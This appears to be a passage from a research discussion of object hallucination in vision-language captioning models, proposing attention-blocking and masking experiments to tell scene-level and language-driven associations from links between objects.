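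The attention measurements don't show that the effect passes through links between objects. Merlo and colleagues' ratio compares one object with everything around it, and the hallucination studies measure attention from words to the image. The association between plate and fork could affect the caption in other ways. The vision encoder might represent the whole scene as a meal, the language model might combine information from the plate and the table only when it writes the next word, or the word "plate" might be enough to make the model write "fork".

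Researchers could distinguish the last possibility from the others by having the model continue a fixed caption. They could cover the plate in the image but keep the word "plate" in the caption, or replace the word but keep the plate visible, and compare how much each change lowers the probability of "fork". A large drop from replacing the word and a small one from covering the plate would suggest that the association comes mostly from language.

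COOCO's pictures are better suited to testing attention between objects because they contain both objects. When noise partly hides a laptop, researchers could block the attention linking it to the desk, as in the dog-and-leash test, and check whether the model becomes less likely to answer "laptop".
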